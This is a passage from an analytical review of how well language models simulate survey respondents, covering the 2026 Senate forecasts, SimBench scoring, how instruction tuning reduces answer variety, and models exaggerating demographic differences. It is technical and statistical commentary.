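It is also unclear how much of the remaining error in THESEUS comes from the language model. The statistical models that predicted the agents' party, ideology and other attitudes were off by about 3.6 points on average. Morris and colleagues subtract this from the total of 6.6 and attribute the other 3.0 points to the language model. But the 3.6 points measure errors in the agents' profiles, not in their answers to the 16 questions, and errors from the two stages can cancel or reinforce each other. The language model's share could therefore be well above or below 3 points.

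### The 2026 Senate elections

Tests on past elections can make a model look better than it is, because its training text may include the result. Morris cites Yu and colleagues (2024) as an example of enthusiasm for synthetic polling. Their model reproduced the state results of the 2020 presidential election with a correlation above 0.9 and predicted the right winner. However, a model could do this by reproducing results from its training text. A high correlation also doesn't rule out a large error, since adding 5 points to one party's predicted share in every state would leave the correlation unchanged.

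Memory may also have helped GPT-3 in Argyle and colleagues' test. Its error was largest for 2020, the only election in the test held after its training text ended, but three elections are too few to tell whether memory was the reason.

For the 2026 midterms, Verasight fixed its synthetic forecasts for 14 competitive Senate races five weeks before election day. It drew 1,000 personas for each state from a detailed table of the population, adjusted to match the 2024 election result and Pew's 2026 figures for party identification. GPT-6-sol, an OpenAI model much newer than those in the earlier tests, gave the probability that each persona would vote for either party. Verasight then compared the forecasts and the polling averages from the same day with preliminary results:

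| | Synthetic forecasts | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error on the margin between the parties (points) | 8.3 | 6.4 |
| Average error towards Republicans (points) | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| Typical error after removing that average | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| Correct winners, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

An error on the margin is about twice the error on one party's share, so 8.3 points is roughly 4 points per party. The third row is derived from the first two. Subtracting the square of the average error from the square of the overall error leaves the part that varied from state to state. By this calculation, the shared error towards Republicans accounts for about two thirds of the difference in squared error between the synthetic forecasts and the polls. The synthetic forecasts were not much worse than the polls at predicting differences between states.

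The polls erred in the same direction. *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (Keeter, 2026) found that pre-election polls across the country generally had the right party ahead but understated the Democrats' advantage. Interviewing more people would not necessarily have corrected this error, just as adding more agents would not have corrected the error in THESEUS.

The Senate result is better evidence than a test on a past election, but the 14 races shared a large error, so they provide much less evidence than 14 independent tests would, and the difference of one correct winner means very little. In a year when the polls underestimated Republicans, the same synthetic forecasts might have beaten the polls.

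Synthetic respondents were least accurate for young voters, independents and people who had not voted in 2024. Party and past vote are little help in predicting these groups, and GPT-3 had the same difficulty with independents. The synthetic forecasts generally got the direction of differences between groups right but understated their size.

Verasight has a commercial interest in the polls doing better, and it built the synthetic system that lost to them. A company that sells synthetic polls has the opposite interest and could reasonably object that its own system is better. It could support that objection by publishing forecasts before an election, as Verasight's test required, since neither side can influence the election result used to judge the forecasts.

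### Questions that people cannot answer

Questions about factual knowledge create a different problem. When a survey asks people to name the holder of some office, it is usually measuring how many can. The right answer is often in a language model's training text, but to imitate the public, the model has to give wrong answers in the right proportion and for the right personas.

Suppose 40% of people know the answer to a question with four options, and the others guess at random. A quarter of the guesses will be right, so the share of correct answers is

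40% + 60% / 4 = 55%.

If the survey also offers "don't know" and half of those who don't know choose it, only 30% of the sample guesses, and the share of correct answers falls to 47.5%. A model that answers correctly for every persona gives 100% with or without that option. To get the percentages right, it would have to estimate how many people know the answer and how willing the others are to guess. It would also have to predict which wrong answer people find most plausible, because real guesses are not random.

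More training data may not help a model predict how many people can answer a quiz question, even though a better model will answer more of the questions correctly itself. The Venezuela question was difficult for a similar reason. Its wording described exactly what had happened, but the survey was meant to measure how many people had heard about it.

"Don't know" on an opinion question can mean that a person has never considered the subject or cannot decide. In Morris's 2025 test, GPT-4o-mini almost never gave this answer, although 29% of people gave it on zoning. The prompt asked for the single most likely response for each persona, which tends to remove minority answers, so the test does not show whether the model could estimate how many people are undecided.

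THESEUS solves that problem by asking for probabilities, but its prompt also gave the model ranges for the "don't know" share, 2–5% on presidential approval and 18–35% on unfamiliar policies. A good match on these shares would therefore partly reflect what the researchers already knew about polls.

The instructions may have caused some errors. They listed DC statehood, budget trade-offs, third-party reform and deportation as subjects many Americans have never considered, and said "don't know" should often be the most likely answer for people who pay little attention to politics. After the Venezuela question, the four largest errors were on the budget trade-off, a third-party candidate, deportation and DC statehood. These may simply be difficult subjects, and another question about third parties had an error of only 5.2 points. But deportation was a central issue in Trump's campaign, so it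 seems out of place on a list of subjects people have not considered. Repeating the test without the suggested percentages would show whether they made the predictions worse.

Morris and colleagues suggest predicting separately whether a person has an opinion. The share of people who choose an answer is then

P(answer) = P(has an opinion) × P(answer | has an opinion).

In the human survey, 71% of people had an opinion on zoning and 39% of those wanted to limit the rules, which is 28% of everyone surveyed. In GPT-4o-mini's answers, 100% had an opinion and 59% wanted to limit the rules. Correcting only the share with an opinion would have reduced its estimate of support for limits from 59% to 42%, still 14 points too high.

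## Questions on which people disagree

A model can come close to the survey result just by identifying the most popular answer if 95% of people choose it. When people split 40/35/25, the model also has to estimate how many chose a different answer. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) found that the training that turns a language model into a helpful assistant improves its predictions on questions where people agree and worsens them where people are most divided.

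### How SimBench scores a prediction

SimBench, a fixed set of tests for comparing models, combines 20 datasets, including opinion surveys from several continents, personality questionnaires, moral dilemmas, gambles and ratings of jokes. Hu and colleagues described a group, such as US workers on the online job platform Amazon Mechanical Turk, to each of 45 models and obtained a percentage for every answer option, rather than simulating people one by one. The models made 7,167 predictions about broad populations and 6,343 about narrower groups, such as people aged 30 to 49.

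The score compares the model with a uniform guess, which gives every option the same share:

score = 100 × (1 − model's distance from the human answers / uniform guess's distance from the human answers).

Both distances are total variation distances. A perfect prediction scores 100, and a prediction only as accurate as the uniform guess scores 0. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, scored highest at 40.8, so its error was about 41% smaller than the uniform guess's. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 both scored about 34.5. Most models scored below 20, and ten scored below 0.

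Applying this formula to each question separately would cause trouble where people disagree. Here is a model that makes an error of the same size on two questions:

| | Consensus question | Divided question |
|---|---|---|
| Human answers (%) | 70 / 20 / 10 | 40 / 35 / 25 |
| Model's prediction (%) | 85 / 10 / 5 | 55 / 30 / 15 |
| Model's distance from the human answers | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Uniform guess's distance from the human answers | 0.37 | 0.08 |
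| Score, question by question | 59 | −80 |
| Score, using the average uniform distance | 33 | 33 |

The uniform guess is nearly right on the divided question, so the formula divides by a very small number. It would divide by zero if people split evenly, and a few questions with nearly even splits could outweigh thousands of others in the average. Hu and colleagues therefore divide by the uniform guess's average distance over the whole dataset. In a dataset of just these two questions, that average would be 0.225, and both predictions would score 33.

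With this change, a uniform guess scores 0 only on average. In the example, it would score −63 on the consensus question and 63 on the divided one. Flat predictions therefore score high on divided questions even when the model has no information about them.

None of the 45 models is newer than the spring of 2025, so evidence on later models must come from other tests. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports total variation distances of about 0.06 on opinion surveys for Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, given examples in the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 0.19 on SimBench without examples. The two tests also used different questions, so the gap doesn't measure progress precisely, but models have probably become much better at estimating percentages.

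### Size, reasoning and knowledge

Larger models generally scored higher on SimBench. The instruction-tuned versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 scored −0.2 with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), 16.6 with 70 billion and 28.4 with 405 billion. Scores rose by roughly 16 to 18 points for every tenfold increase in size, so each further gain of that size requires adding far more parameters than the last.

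Larger models do not always predict better. Google's Gemma 3 did no better with 27 billion parameters than with 12 billion. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) compared twelve models on 30 tests and found that smaller ones often did better. On the paper's own quality scale, GPT-4.1-mini scored 61, compared with 50 for the full GPT-4.1.

Longer reasoning made little difference to scores on SimBench. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 1.3 points lower when it reasoned before answering, and OpenAI's o4-mini scored 1.2 points higher when Hu and colleagues raised its reasoning effort. Step-by-step reasoning did reduce the error of Verasight's THESEUS agents, so the benefit may depend on the model or on how detailed the profiles are.

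Hu and colleagues also compared eight models' SimBench scores with their results on other benchmarks. The correlation was 0.94 with MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge and reasoning across academic subjects, but only 0.48 with a test of advanced mathematics. Eight models are too few to estimate these correlations precisely. Still, a model that improves greatly at mathematics will not necessarily predict surveys much better.

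### Opinions, choices and jokes

Models were best at predicting stated opinions and self-descriptions. On OpinionQA, a collection of US survey questions, the best models scored about 60. Scores were lower when people had to make a choice, such as which of two gambles to take or what to do in a moral dilemma. Even the best models often did worse than a uniform guess on questions about Machiavellianism (a willingness to manipulate others), belief in conspiracy theories and how funny a joke is.

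Hu and colleagues suggest that models reproduce people's stated values better than they reproduce people's behavior, and that safety training discourages models from simulating socially unwelcome views. But part of the ranking probably reflects how evenly people's answers split rather than how badly the models erred.

The evidence for this is their regression on the raw distances, which holds the model and the level of human disagreement constant. Distances for gambles were 0.10 smaller than for Afrobarometer, an opinion survey on which models score well, and almost as small as for OpinionQA. For Machiavellianism and conspiracy beliefs, they were 0.02 smaller than for Afrobarometer. A model can be only moderately wrong on such questions and still do worse than a uniform guess if people's answers are spread almost evenly. For jokes, however, the distances were 0.11 larger than for Afrobarometer,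 so the models did predict the ratings poorly.

### The effect of instruction tuning

Developers first train a base model only to predict text. They then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer, which produces an instruction-tuned model. To find out how this second stage affects predictions, Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their tuned versions and grouped the questions by response entropy, a measure of how evenly people spread their answers. For k options with shares p,

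response entropy = −Σ p log p / log k.

The entropy is 0 if everybody gives the same answer and 1 if every option gets the same share. The consensus question in the table above has an entropy of 0.73, and the divided question 0.98.

Instruction tuning raised scores by up to 40 points on the questions with the most agreement. The gain shrank steadily as the entropy of people's answers rose, disappeared at around 0.8 and became a loss on the most divided questions. On a yes-or-no question, an entropy of 0.8 corresponds to a split of 76 to 24, so tuning can lower scores even when a clear majority gives the same answer.

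The correlation between entropy and the gain from tuning was −0.942, but this was calculated from averages over groups of questions with similar entropy. Averaging hides most of the variation between individual questions, so entropy predicts the effect of tuning on any single question much less well.

The result also doesn't establish that base models can predict how people divide. A uniform guess would show the same pattern even more strongly. On a yes-or-no question, its distance from the human answers is 0.50 when everyone agrees and 0 when people split evenly. The base models were often close to a uniform guess. The best of them scored 15.9 overall, and the base version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters scored 1.2. Some of their advantage on divided questions must come simply from flatter predictions.

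### Why training for preferred answers reduces variety

Suppose 60% of the relevant training text supports a policy and 40% opposes it. A base model that gives support a probability of q has an average training penalty of

−0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q).

This penalty is smallest at q = 0.6, when the model matches the split. It becomes infinite if the model gives either answer zero probability, so base training strongly discourages ignoring the minority answer.

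Training on preferences rewards the model for answers that people rate highly. Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, show that if the reward depends on matching the view of an unknown person, the best strategy is to give the majority answer every time. This matches more people than reproducing the split does. They apply this argument to language models in general, including the first stage of training, in which models learn to predict the next word. But the penalty used in that stage favors reproducing the split, so the argument fits preference training better. *What a Calibrated Probability Hides* (2026) makes a similar point about two common methods of preference training, which fit one target for each prompt and treat disagreement as noise.

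Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the base model, which preserves some variety. With this penalty, the ideal result of training is

odds of an answer after training = odds before × exp(reward advantage / β),

where β is the weight of the penalty. If support starts at 60% and its reward is higher by 2β, it ends at 92%. A consistent preference for one answer can therefore turn a modest majority into near-unanimity without any change in what the model knows about the public.

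Hu and colleagues tested this explanation with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable, in this case the entropy of the model's predictions. Instruction tuning lowered that entropy by 0.11, and lower entropy was associated with lower scores, which accounted for a loss of 1.74 points. The rest of the effect was a gain of 6.46 points, which they attribute to better instruction-following. The net gain of 4.72 points explains how instruction-tuned models can be the best overall predictors even though tuning reduces variety.

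However, the gain of 6.46 points may come from a difference in how Hu and colleagues obtained the models' answers. For base models, they used the probability of each option as the next word. They asked tuned models to write out percentages, because this was far more accurate for those models than using next-word probabilities. The comparison therefore changes both the training and the method of answering, and the analysis cannot separate their effects.

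### Estimating a split and producing one

*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tests three pairs of base and tuned models in two ways, using 59 questions about economic opinions from a 2019 Pew survey. In one test, the model estimates the percentages directly. In the other, it gives many free-text interview answers, and a second model sorts these into the survey's four options. The table shows the average total variation distance from the human answers.

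| Model | Estimating percentages: base | Estimating percentages: tuned | Giving individual answers: base | Giving individual answers: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | 0.236 | 0.213 | 0.263 | 0.458 |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion | 0.278 | 0.285 | 0.248 | 0.372 |
| Olmo 3 and 3.1, 32 billion | 0.223 | 0.185 | 0.274 | 0.427 |

A uniform guess had a distance of 0.271. Tuning helped two of the three models estimate percentages but made all three much worse at producing a realistic set of individual answers. The tuned models' answers were very repetitive, even at a setting that made their word choice more random.

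These results qualify SimBench's finding. Tuned models can lose variety in their own answers yet keep, or even improve, their ability to estimate how others answer. This fits Doudkin's finding that asking directly for national percentages works better than simulating sets of answers.

The base models' individual answers were hardly better than a uniform guess when measured by total variation distance. They did clearly better on a measure that also counts how far along the scale the answers would have to move, which suggests that their errors tended to fall on neighboring options. The base models also reproduced which demographic groups resembled each other, although they shrank the differences between groups to about 70% of their real size. The tuned models roughly doubled those differences. So the base models' success on divided questions doesn't come only from flat predictions.

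It is unclear whether the same trade-off applies to the strongest models, because their developers do not release the base versions. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest distance for estimated percentages, at 0.142, but Grief-Albert and colleagues did not have it give individual answers.

Further training can restore some of the variety. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a model called Chiron partly on virtual respondents whose answers matched the averages and spreads published for real experiments. They tested it on 25 effects from studies it had not seen. Researchers often express an effect as the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers, so if a model's answers have a quarter of the human spread, a correctly predicted difference looks four times as large as it should. Chiron's average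 error in these effect sizes was 0.22, compared with 1.25 to 3.90 for general-purpose frontier models. The test covers experiments, so it doesn't show how well Chiron would predict an opinion poll.

### Groups that answer almost unanimously

When a model's answers lose variety, groups of synthetic respondents can become nearly unanimous on subjects that divide real people. Li and colleagues examined two such subjects, abortion and the treatment of unauthorized immigrants, using the 2020 ANES. They divided its respondents into 395 subgroups by sex, race, education and religion, gave GPT-4 a description of each subgroup and recorded the probability it assigned to each answer. They counted a subgroup as near-unanimous if more than 95% chose the same answer.

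On abortion, 80% of GPT-4's subgroups were near-unanimous, compared with 40% of human subgroups. On immigration, almost all of GPT-4's subgroups were near-unanimous, compared with 30% of human subgroups. The real contrast is probably larger, because small samples make people look more uniform than they are. The human subgroups averaged only about 16 respondents. In a group of 20 or fewer, a single dissenter is enough to miss the 5% threshold, but a subgroup of one person is unanimous by definition.

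On immigration, giving nearly unanimous answers even improved GPT-4's match with individuals. Its answers had a 55% chance of matching those of real respondents in the same subgroup, compared with 45% for answers that perfectly reproduced each subgroup's true distribution.

Near-unanimity also makes the topline unstable. If nearly every subgroup gives a single answer, a persona detail that changes this answer in many subgroups also shifts the topline. When the personas included sex, race and education, GPT-4's dominant answer was that a woman should always be able to obtain an abortion, which half the human sample also chose. Adding religion to the personas changed the dominant answer to one that the law should permit abortion only after rape or incest or when the woman's life is in danger.

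GPT-4 is an old model, but current ones have the same problem when they answer as one persona at a time. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, had 640 Korean personas choose between two positions on questions about the environment and the country's low birth rate. These are the shares choosing the first position:

| Subject | People | GPT-6-sol |
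|---|---|---|
| Environmental priorities | 68% | 90% |
| How to protect the environment | 54% | 43% |
| Climate strategy | 70% | 97% |
| Climate technology | 51% | 12% |
| Work and family | 61% | 100% |
| Education and childcare | 58% | 79% |
| Economic support | 56% | 11% |
| Housing | 53% | 98% |

GPT-6-sol was off by 31 points on average, while guessing an even split on every question would have been off by 9. On three questions the model also put the wrong side ahead, so exaggerating the majority does not fully explain its errors. Making its answers more random left the average error at 31 points, and using the study's five other models did not solve the problem either.

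Jang and colleagues also used the original questionnaires and compared pairs of respondents matched on sex, age group, education and region. Two personas picked an identical pair of options 46 to 47% of the time, compared with 4 to 8% for two real people.

### Socially unwelcome answers

Preference training might also affect which answer a model favors. In *Random Silicon Sampling* (2024), Sun, Lee and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer ten ANES questions and found lopsided results on several sensitive subjects. About 90% of the synthetic respondents said that growing racial and ethnic diversity made the United States a better place to live. When asked whether it is better for a family if the man works outside the home and the woman stays at home, 96% said it makes no difference.

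The size of the error varied by race:

| | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity makes the country better, white respondents | 54% | 87% |
| Diversity makes the country better, Black respondents | 55% | 98% |
| Approve of same-sex marriage, white respondents | 70% | 77% |
| Approve of same-sex marriage, Black respondents | 57% | 96% |

Sun and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5 to give harmless answers and that this training outweighed the personas. But in all four rows GPT-3.5 exaggerated an answer that most people gave, which a model that simply favored the most common answer would also do. GPT-3.5 may also have predicted Black Americans' views on marriage mainly from their party, since the personas included party and Black Americans are more likely than white Americans to be Democrats. A clearer test would use questions to which most people give the unwelcome answer.

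*An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a man born in the 1970s who agreed that university matters more for a boy than for a girl. A model answering as him strongly disagreed, on the grounds that he would value education equally for both. The three models tested produced one-sided arguments on half of the 16 World Values Survey questions about gender, politics and religion, whatever the person's demographics.

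Avoiding offense can't explain all of these fixed views. The models also consistently supported a government's right to use video surveillance in public places, which many people would not find harmless or especially welcome. Yu and colleagues attribute the fixed views to preference training, but they did not test any base models, so the views could also come from the original training text.

SimBench provides some evidence that some models can simulate unwelcome opinions. GPT-4.1 scored 61.9 on a questionnaire about right-wing authoritarianism, which was one of its best results and far above the scores of the other leading models. The questionnaire had only 22 questions, but the result suggests that whether a model avoids such opinions depends on the model and the subject.

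### Disagreement between people and inconsistency in one person

Response entropy measures how answers vary across a population at one time, not how consistently each person answers. If a population splits evenly on a yes-or-no question, entropy is 1 whether half the people always answer yes and half always answer no, or nobody has a settled view and everyone answers as if tossing a coin. If a researcher asked the same people again, all of them would repeat their answer in the first case, but only about half would in the second.

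If pᵢ is the probability that person i answers yes, and p is the average for the population, then

p(1 − p) = variance of pᵢ between people + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

The left side is the total variation in the answers. The first term on the right is lasting disagreement between people, and the second is inconsistency within each person. In the example, the total is 0.25 in both cases, but all of it is disagreement in the first case and inconsistency in the second.

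SimBench and the studies of abortion, immigration and Korean policy all measure total disagreement, across a population or within a group. They do not separate stable differences between people from randomness in each person's answers, because that requires asking the same people twice. The distinction doesn't matter for predicting a topline, but the randomness limits how well individual answers can be predicted, because even someone with perfect knowledge of a person could not predict an answer that the person picks more or less at random.

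*Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) compares a model's accuracy with how consistently people repeat their own answers. Over 68 questions, people repeated their answer 82% of the time on average, and the model predicted it correctly 76% of the time. Questions that people answered less consistently tended to be harder for the model, with a rank correlation of 0.64. The paper attributes this to ambiguous questions.

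Agreement between people could produce the same correlation. Suppose everyone has a 95% chance of answering yes each time they are asked, independent of their previous answer. About 90% will give the same answer twice, and a model that always predicts yes will be right 95% of the time. If the chance is 50%, both figures fall to 50%. People have no settled opinion in either case, but their answers are more consistent and easier to predict on the question with more agreement. To find out whether inconsistency itself makes people harder to predict, researchers would have to compare questions with similar response entropy but different rates of repeated answers.

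## How far demographics can predict a person's answer

A persona contains only a few facts about a person, so even settled opinions are hard to predict from it. Two college-educated women of 45 who live in Ohio and vote Democratic may disagree about the death penalty. If they do, a model given just these facts can predict both answers correctly only by luck.

### The ceiling on accuracy

The best strategy for predicting individuals is to give everyone the most common answer among people with the same demographics. Its accuracy sets a ceiling for any predictor that uses only those demographics:

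highest possible accuracy = Σ w × m, summed over all groups,

where w is a group's share of the population and m is the share of the group that gives its most common answer.

In the earlier example of two equally large age groups, 60% of younger people and 40% of older people answer yes, so the ceiling on accuracy is 60%. The model that makes every younger persona answer yes and every older one answer no reaches that ceiling and gets the overall share of yes answers right, but it widens the gap between the groups from 20 points to 100.

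Statisticians measure how much of the variation in answers goes with group membership by eta-squared:

η² = variance of the group averages / total variance of the answers.

With yes scored as 1 and no as 0, the total variance among people is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The group averages, 0.6 and 0.4, both differ from the overall average by 0.1, so the variance between groups is 0.1² = 0.01. Group membership therefore explains 0.01 / 0.25 = 4% of the variance in people's answers (η²), compared with 100% in the model's answers.

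The limit applies to conventional statistics too. Kim and Zilinsky (2022), in *Division Does Not Imply Predictability*, used demographic labels from US surveys between 1952 and 2020 to predict how people voted and which party they identified with. Their models correctly predicted 63.9% of choices between the two main parties and 63.4% of party identifications. Logistic regression and more flexible machine learning methods gave similar results, which suggests that the limit comes from the demographics rather than the method.

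Many personas, like those in Argyle and colleagues' GPT-3 test, also include party and ideology, which researchers often count as demographics. These traits improve the best possible prediction far more for some questions than for others. In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (2024), persona traits explained over 70% of the variation in answers to the ANES, but only 1.4 to 10.6% of the variation in how people labeled texts in subjective tasks. In the Taiwanese election survey, Ku and colleagues found that a regression on five demographic variables correctly predicted 47.0% of answers, barely more than the 46.6% from always guessing the most common answer.

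### Four models against a lookup table

Nobody can directly measure the limit on how well demographics predict answers, because that would take many respondents with every combination of traits. Researchers can instead fit a demographic baseline to human answers and check whether a language model beats it. Chen, Zhu and Zheng did this in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, using ten questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of US adults, and 16 from the World Values Survey in 63 countries. The US questions covered happiness, trust in others, the death penalty, marijuana, abortion, gun permits, gender roles and confidence in banks. The international ones covered economic values, corruption, immigration, science, religion and morals.

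Chen and colleagues' main baseline is a lookup table. For the US questions, it predicts the most common answer among people with the same education, race, sex and political views as the respondent. If there are fewer than 20 such people, it uses everyone with the same education and race, and if that group is also too small, the whole sample. For the World Values Survey, it starts with country, education and age group, then falls back on country alone. They built the table from half of the respondents and tested it on the other half.

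Four models received the demographics of about 100 people per question. The US personas included party and political views, but the international ones included nothing about politics. The table shows the percentage of individual answers that each model predicted correctly. "Single" means the model gave one answer. "Distribution" means it gave a probability for every option, and the most probable option counted as its prediction.

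| | US, single | US, distribution | 63 countries, single | 63 countries, distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.7 | 58.3 | 17.0 | 26.9* |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.3 | 58.9 | 23.6 | 27.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 49.6 | 50.9* | 17.9 | 18.2* |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 56.9 | 58.2 | 24.9 | 26.7 |
| Lookup table | 58.9 | 58.9 | 38.8 | 38.8 |

(The starred figures leave out unusable responses, which made up between 40% and 85% of the total. Counting them as errors would reduce Claude Haiku's 26.9% to about 16%.)

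On US attitudes, the best language model only matched the lookup table, while a logistic regression on the same demographics reached 62.2%. The models therefore did not use all the information in the demographics. On values, the models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the table.

The comparison is hard on the language models because the table draws on thousands of human answers to the same question it has to predict. For the World Values Survey, the table could use an average of about 700 people per country, while the models had no survey answers. A researcher with a new question cannot build such a table. Chen and colleagues are right that the models add nothing about individuals when human data exist, but for a new question the result shows only how far the models fall short of what demographics could predict.

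Scoring by exact matches also makes the gap on values look larger than it is. Eleven of the 16 questions use a ten-point scale, on which predicting 7 for someone who answered 8 counts as a complete miss. On average, the larger Llama model was off by 1.83 scale points and the table by 1.74. This comparison slightly favors the language models, because the table returns the most common answer, which is the best choice for exact matches, whereas the median gives the smallest average distance. A table of medians would probably have been off by less than 1.74.

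Country was the most important trait in the international test, and language models may reproduce differences between cultures less accurately than differences between old and young people. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a comparison with 67,201 people in 74 countries that found models recovered most demographic patterns in economic preferences but only about half of the cultural dimensions.

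### One answer or a probability for each

The distribution prompt predicted the answers of whole populations far more accurately than the single-answer prompt. Chen and colleagues measured the error with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. On US attitudes, the divergence fell from 0.056–0.090 with single answers to 0.011–0.023 with distributions. On values, it fell from 0.274 to 0.037 for Claude Sonnet.

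Individual predictions improved so little because accurate probabilities for a group don't identify which people in it will give each answer. Suppose that 60 of 100 people with the same persona answer yes and that the model's estimate is exactly right. If it has to give a single answer, it predicts yes for all 100, which is right for 60 people but misstates the group's split by 40 points. Probabilities of 60% yes and 40% no match the split exactly, but predicting yes for everyone is still right only 60% of the time.

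A distribution prompt can therefore improve individual predictions only if it changes which option the model rates most likely. This happened on the values questions, where Claude Sonnet gained 4 percentage points but stayed 11 points below the lookup table.

Chen and colleagues also scored the probabilities themselves. Log-loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability given to the person's actual answer. On values, it was 1.88 for Claude Sonnet and 1.85 for the lookup table, equivalent to typical probabilities (geometric means) of 15.3% and 15.7%. The model did nearly as well as the table by this measure, though it was much worse at picking the exact answer. The gap was wider on the Brier score, which is based on squared errors, with 0.81 for the model and 0.74 for the table (lower is better).

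The two prompts also produced different results in other tests. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), 300 requests to name one travel destination produced only two different places, while a single request for a distribution produced 35. More varied answers aren't necessarily more accurate, but *BehaviorBench* (2026) compared both methods with human data and found that most general-purpose models were more accurate when they stated the distribution. Models trained to imitate human behavior tended to be more accurate when they gave individual answers.

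The choice of prompt may depend on whether a researcher wants to predict groups or individuals. In *Survey Response Generation* (2025), distribution prompts did well at matching subgroups but were not the best at predicting individuals. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) tested prompts that present the persona as a formal survey record, and found that a change can improve agreement with individuals while making the overall distribution less accurate.

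Small models may also be unable to follow a distribution prompt. The smaller Llama model failed to return usable probabilities 57% of the time on the US questions and 85% of the time on the international ones. The larger Llama model and Claude Sonnet never failed.

### Exaggerated group differences

Chen and colleagues calculated η², the share of variation in answers that a characteristic explains, for people and models to find out whether the models exaggerated the influence of demographics. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in people's confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in a model's answers. For the statement that it is better if the man works and the woman takes care of the home, the figures were about 10% for people and 60 to 69% for the models.

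A high η² does not necessarily mean that a model has exaggerated the gap between groups. It also rises when the answers within each group become too similar. Here are some invented results for two equally large groups on a ten-point scale:

| | Group averages | Standard deviation within each group | η² |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.0 and 6.0 | 2.5 | 4% |
| Model with too large a gap | 4.0 and 7.0 | 2.5 | 26% |
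| Model with the right gap but too little spread | 5.0 and 6.0 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Model with too small a gap and very little spread | 5.4 and 5.6 | 0.2 | 20% |

In the model in the last row, the gap between groups is a fifth of its real size, yet group membership explains five times as much of the variation in answers as it does among people. Researchers therefore have to check the gap between groups and the spread within them separately.

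Models often get both the gaps between groups and the spread within them wrong. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) gave models six traits for each person, including party and ideology, and drew one answer per person from the model's probabilities. Party identification explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in the models' answers as in people's answers. The gaps between Democrats and Republicans were too wide, and the spread within each party was too small. In one survey, that spread was about 60% of the human level for a Gemma model and less than half for a GPT model.

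A company might use synthetic respondents to decide which group of customers to target, so Chen and colleagues also tested how well the models identify the group with the largest share of answers at the upper end of a scale. With single answers, Claude Sonnet's typical gap between the highest and lowest groups was 2.3 times the gap among humans on US attitudes and 2.5 times on values. It picked the wrong group in 50% of cases on US attitudes and 72% on values.

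The model also produced divisions that barely exist among real respondents. On whether the government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people, real respondents with different levels of education were less than 5 points apart, while Claude Sonnet's personas were 74 points apart. In 28% of the cases on values, the gap was at most 10 points among real respondents and at least 25 among the model's personas.

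Some of these figures probably overstate the problem. Chen and colleagues calculated η² for humans from the full surveys but η² for the models from about 100 personas per question, and small samples inflate η². If n people fall into G groups that don't differ, chance gives an average η² of about (G − 1) / (n − 1), which is 6% for 100 people in seven political categories. On the US questions, the median excess over the human η² was 3 to 10 percentage points, depending on the model and prompt, so chance could account for much of it. Chen and colleagues calculated their margins of error by resampling the same personas, which does not remove this bias.

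The gap between the highest and lowest groups has the same weakness. If a sample of 100 people is spread evenly over seven categories, and half of the population in every category is at the upper end of the scale, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 36 points between the highest and lowest categories. This chance gap should be smaller for synthetic answers because they vary less within groups, but a fair comparison would repeat the calculation with samples of 100 people. Sampling noise still cannot explain the largest differences, such as 67% against 1.5% for banks.

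Choosing the wrong group may also make little difference. The share of Americans with a great deal of confidence in banks ranges only from 13% to 24% across the seven political categories. A company that picked a group at 23% instead of the one at 24% would count as wrong, although the two groups differ by only one percentage point.

The exaggeration was no smaller in bigger models. With distribution prompts, the median excess in η² on the US questions was 10.4 percentage points for Claude Sonnet and 5.9 for the smaller Claude Haiku. But the test covered only four models, all older than the strongest ones of December 2026, so it cannot establish a trend. It also used just 26 questions and personas made only of demographics, so it does not rule out better results with richer personal information.

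### Party loyalty on 30 policy issues

*Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, a draft paper by Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), covers a wider range of political questions. It compares 30 models, most of them small enough to run on a researcher's own computer, with over 17,000 Americans who took the 2021 Cooperative Election Study. The survey asked whether people supported each of 30 policies on abortion, the environment, guns and policing, health care, immigration and trade.

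Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku predicted individuals best, getting 72.1% of answers right. According to Shor and colleagues, this is 35% fewer errors than always giving the majority answer, which implies that the majority answer was right about 57% of the time. If they used one majority answer for all 30 questions, rather than a separate one for each, the baseline was too easy to beat. A baseline that gave each party's majority answer would be harder to beat, since the models knew which party each person supported.

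The models that best predicted individual answers were not always the best at predicting the overall level of support. Mistral Small, with 22 billion parameters, got 71.8% of individual answers right but missed the overall level of support by 15.1 points on average. GPT-3.5 got 69.9% right and missed by 10.2 points.

Errors for different parties partly cancelled out, as they did for Verasight's THESEUS agents. These are GPT-3.5's results for some of the groups:

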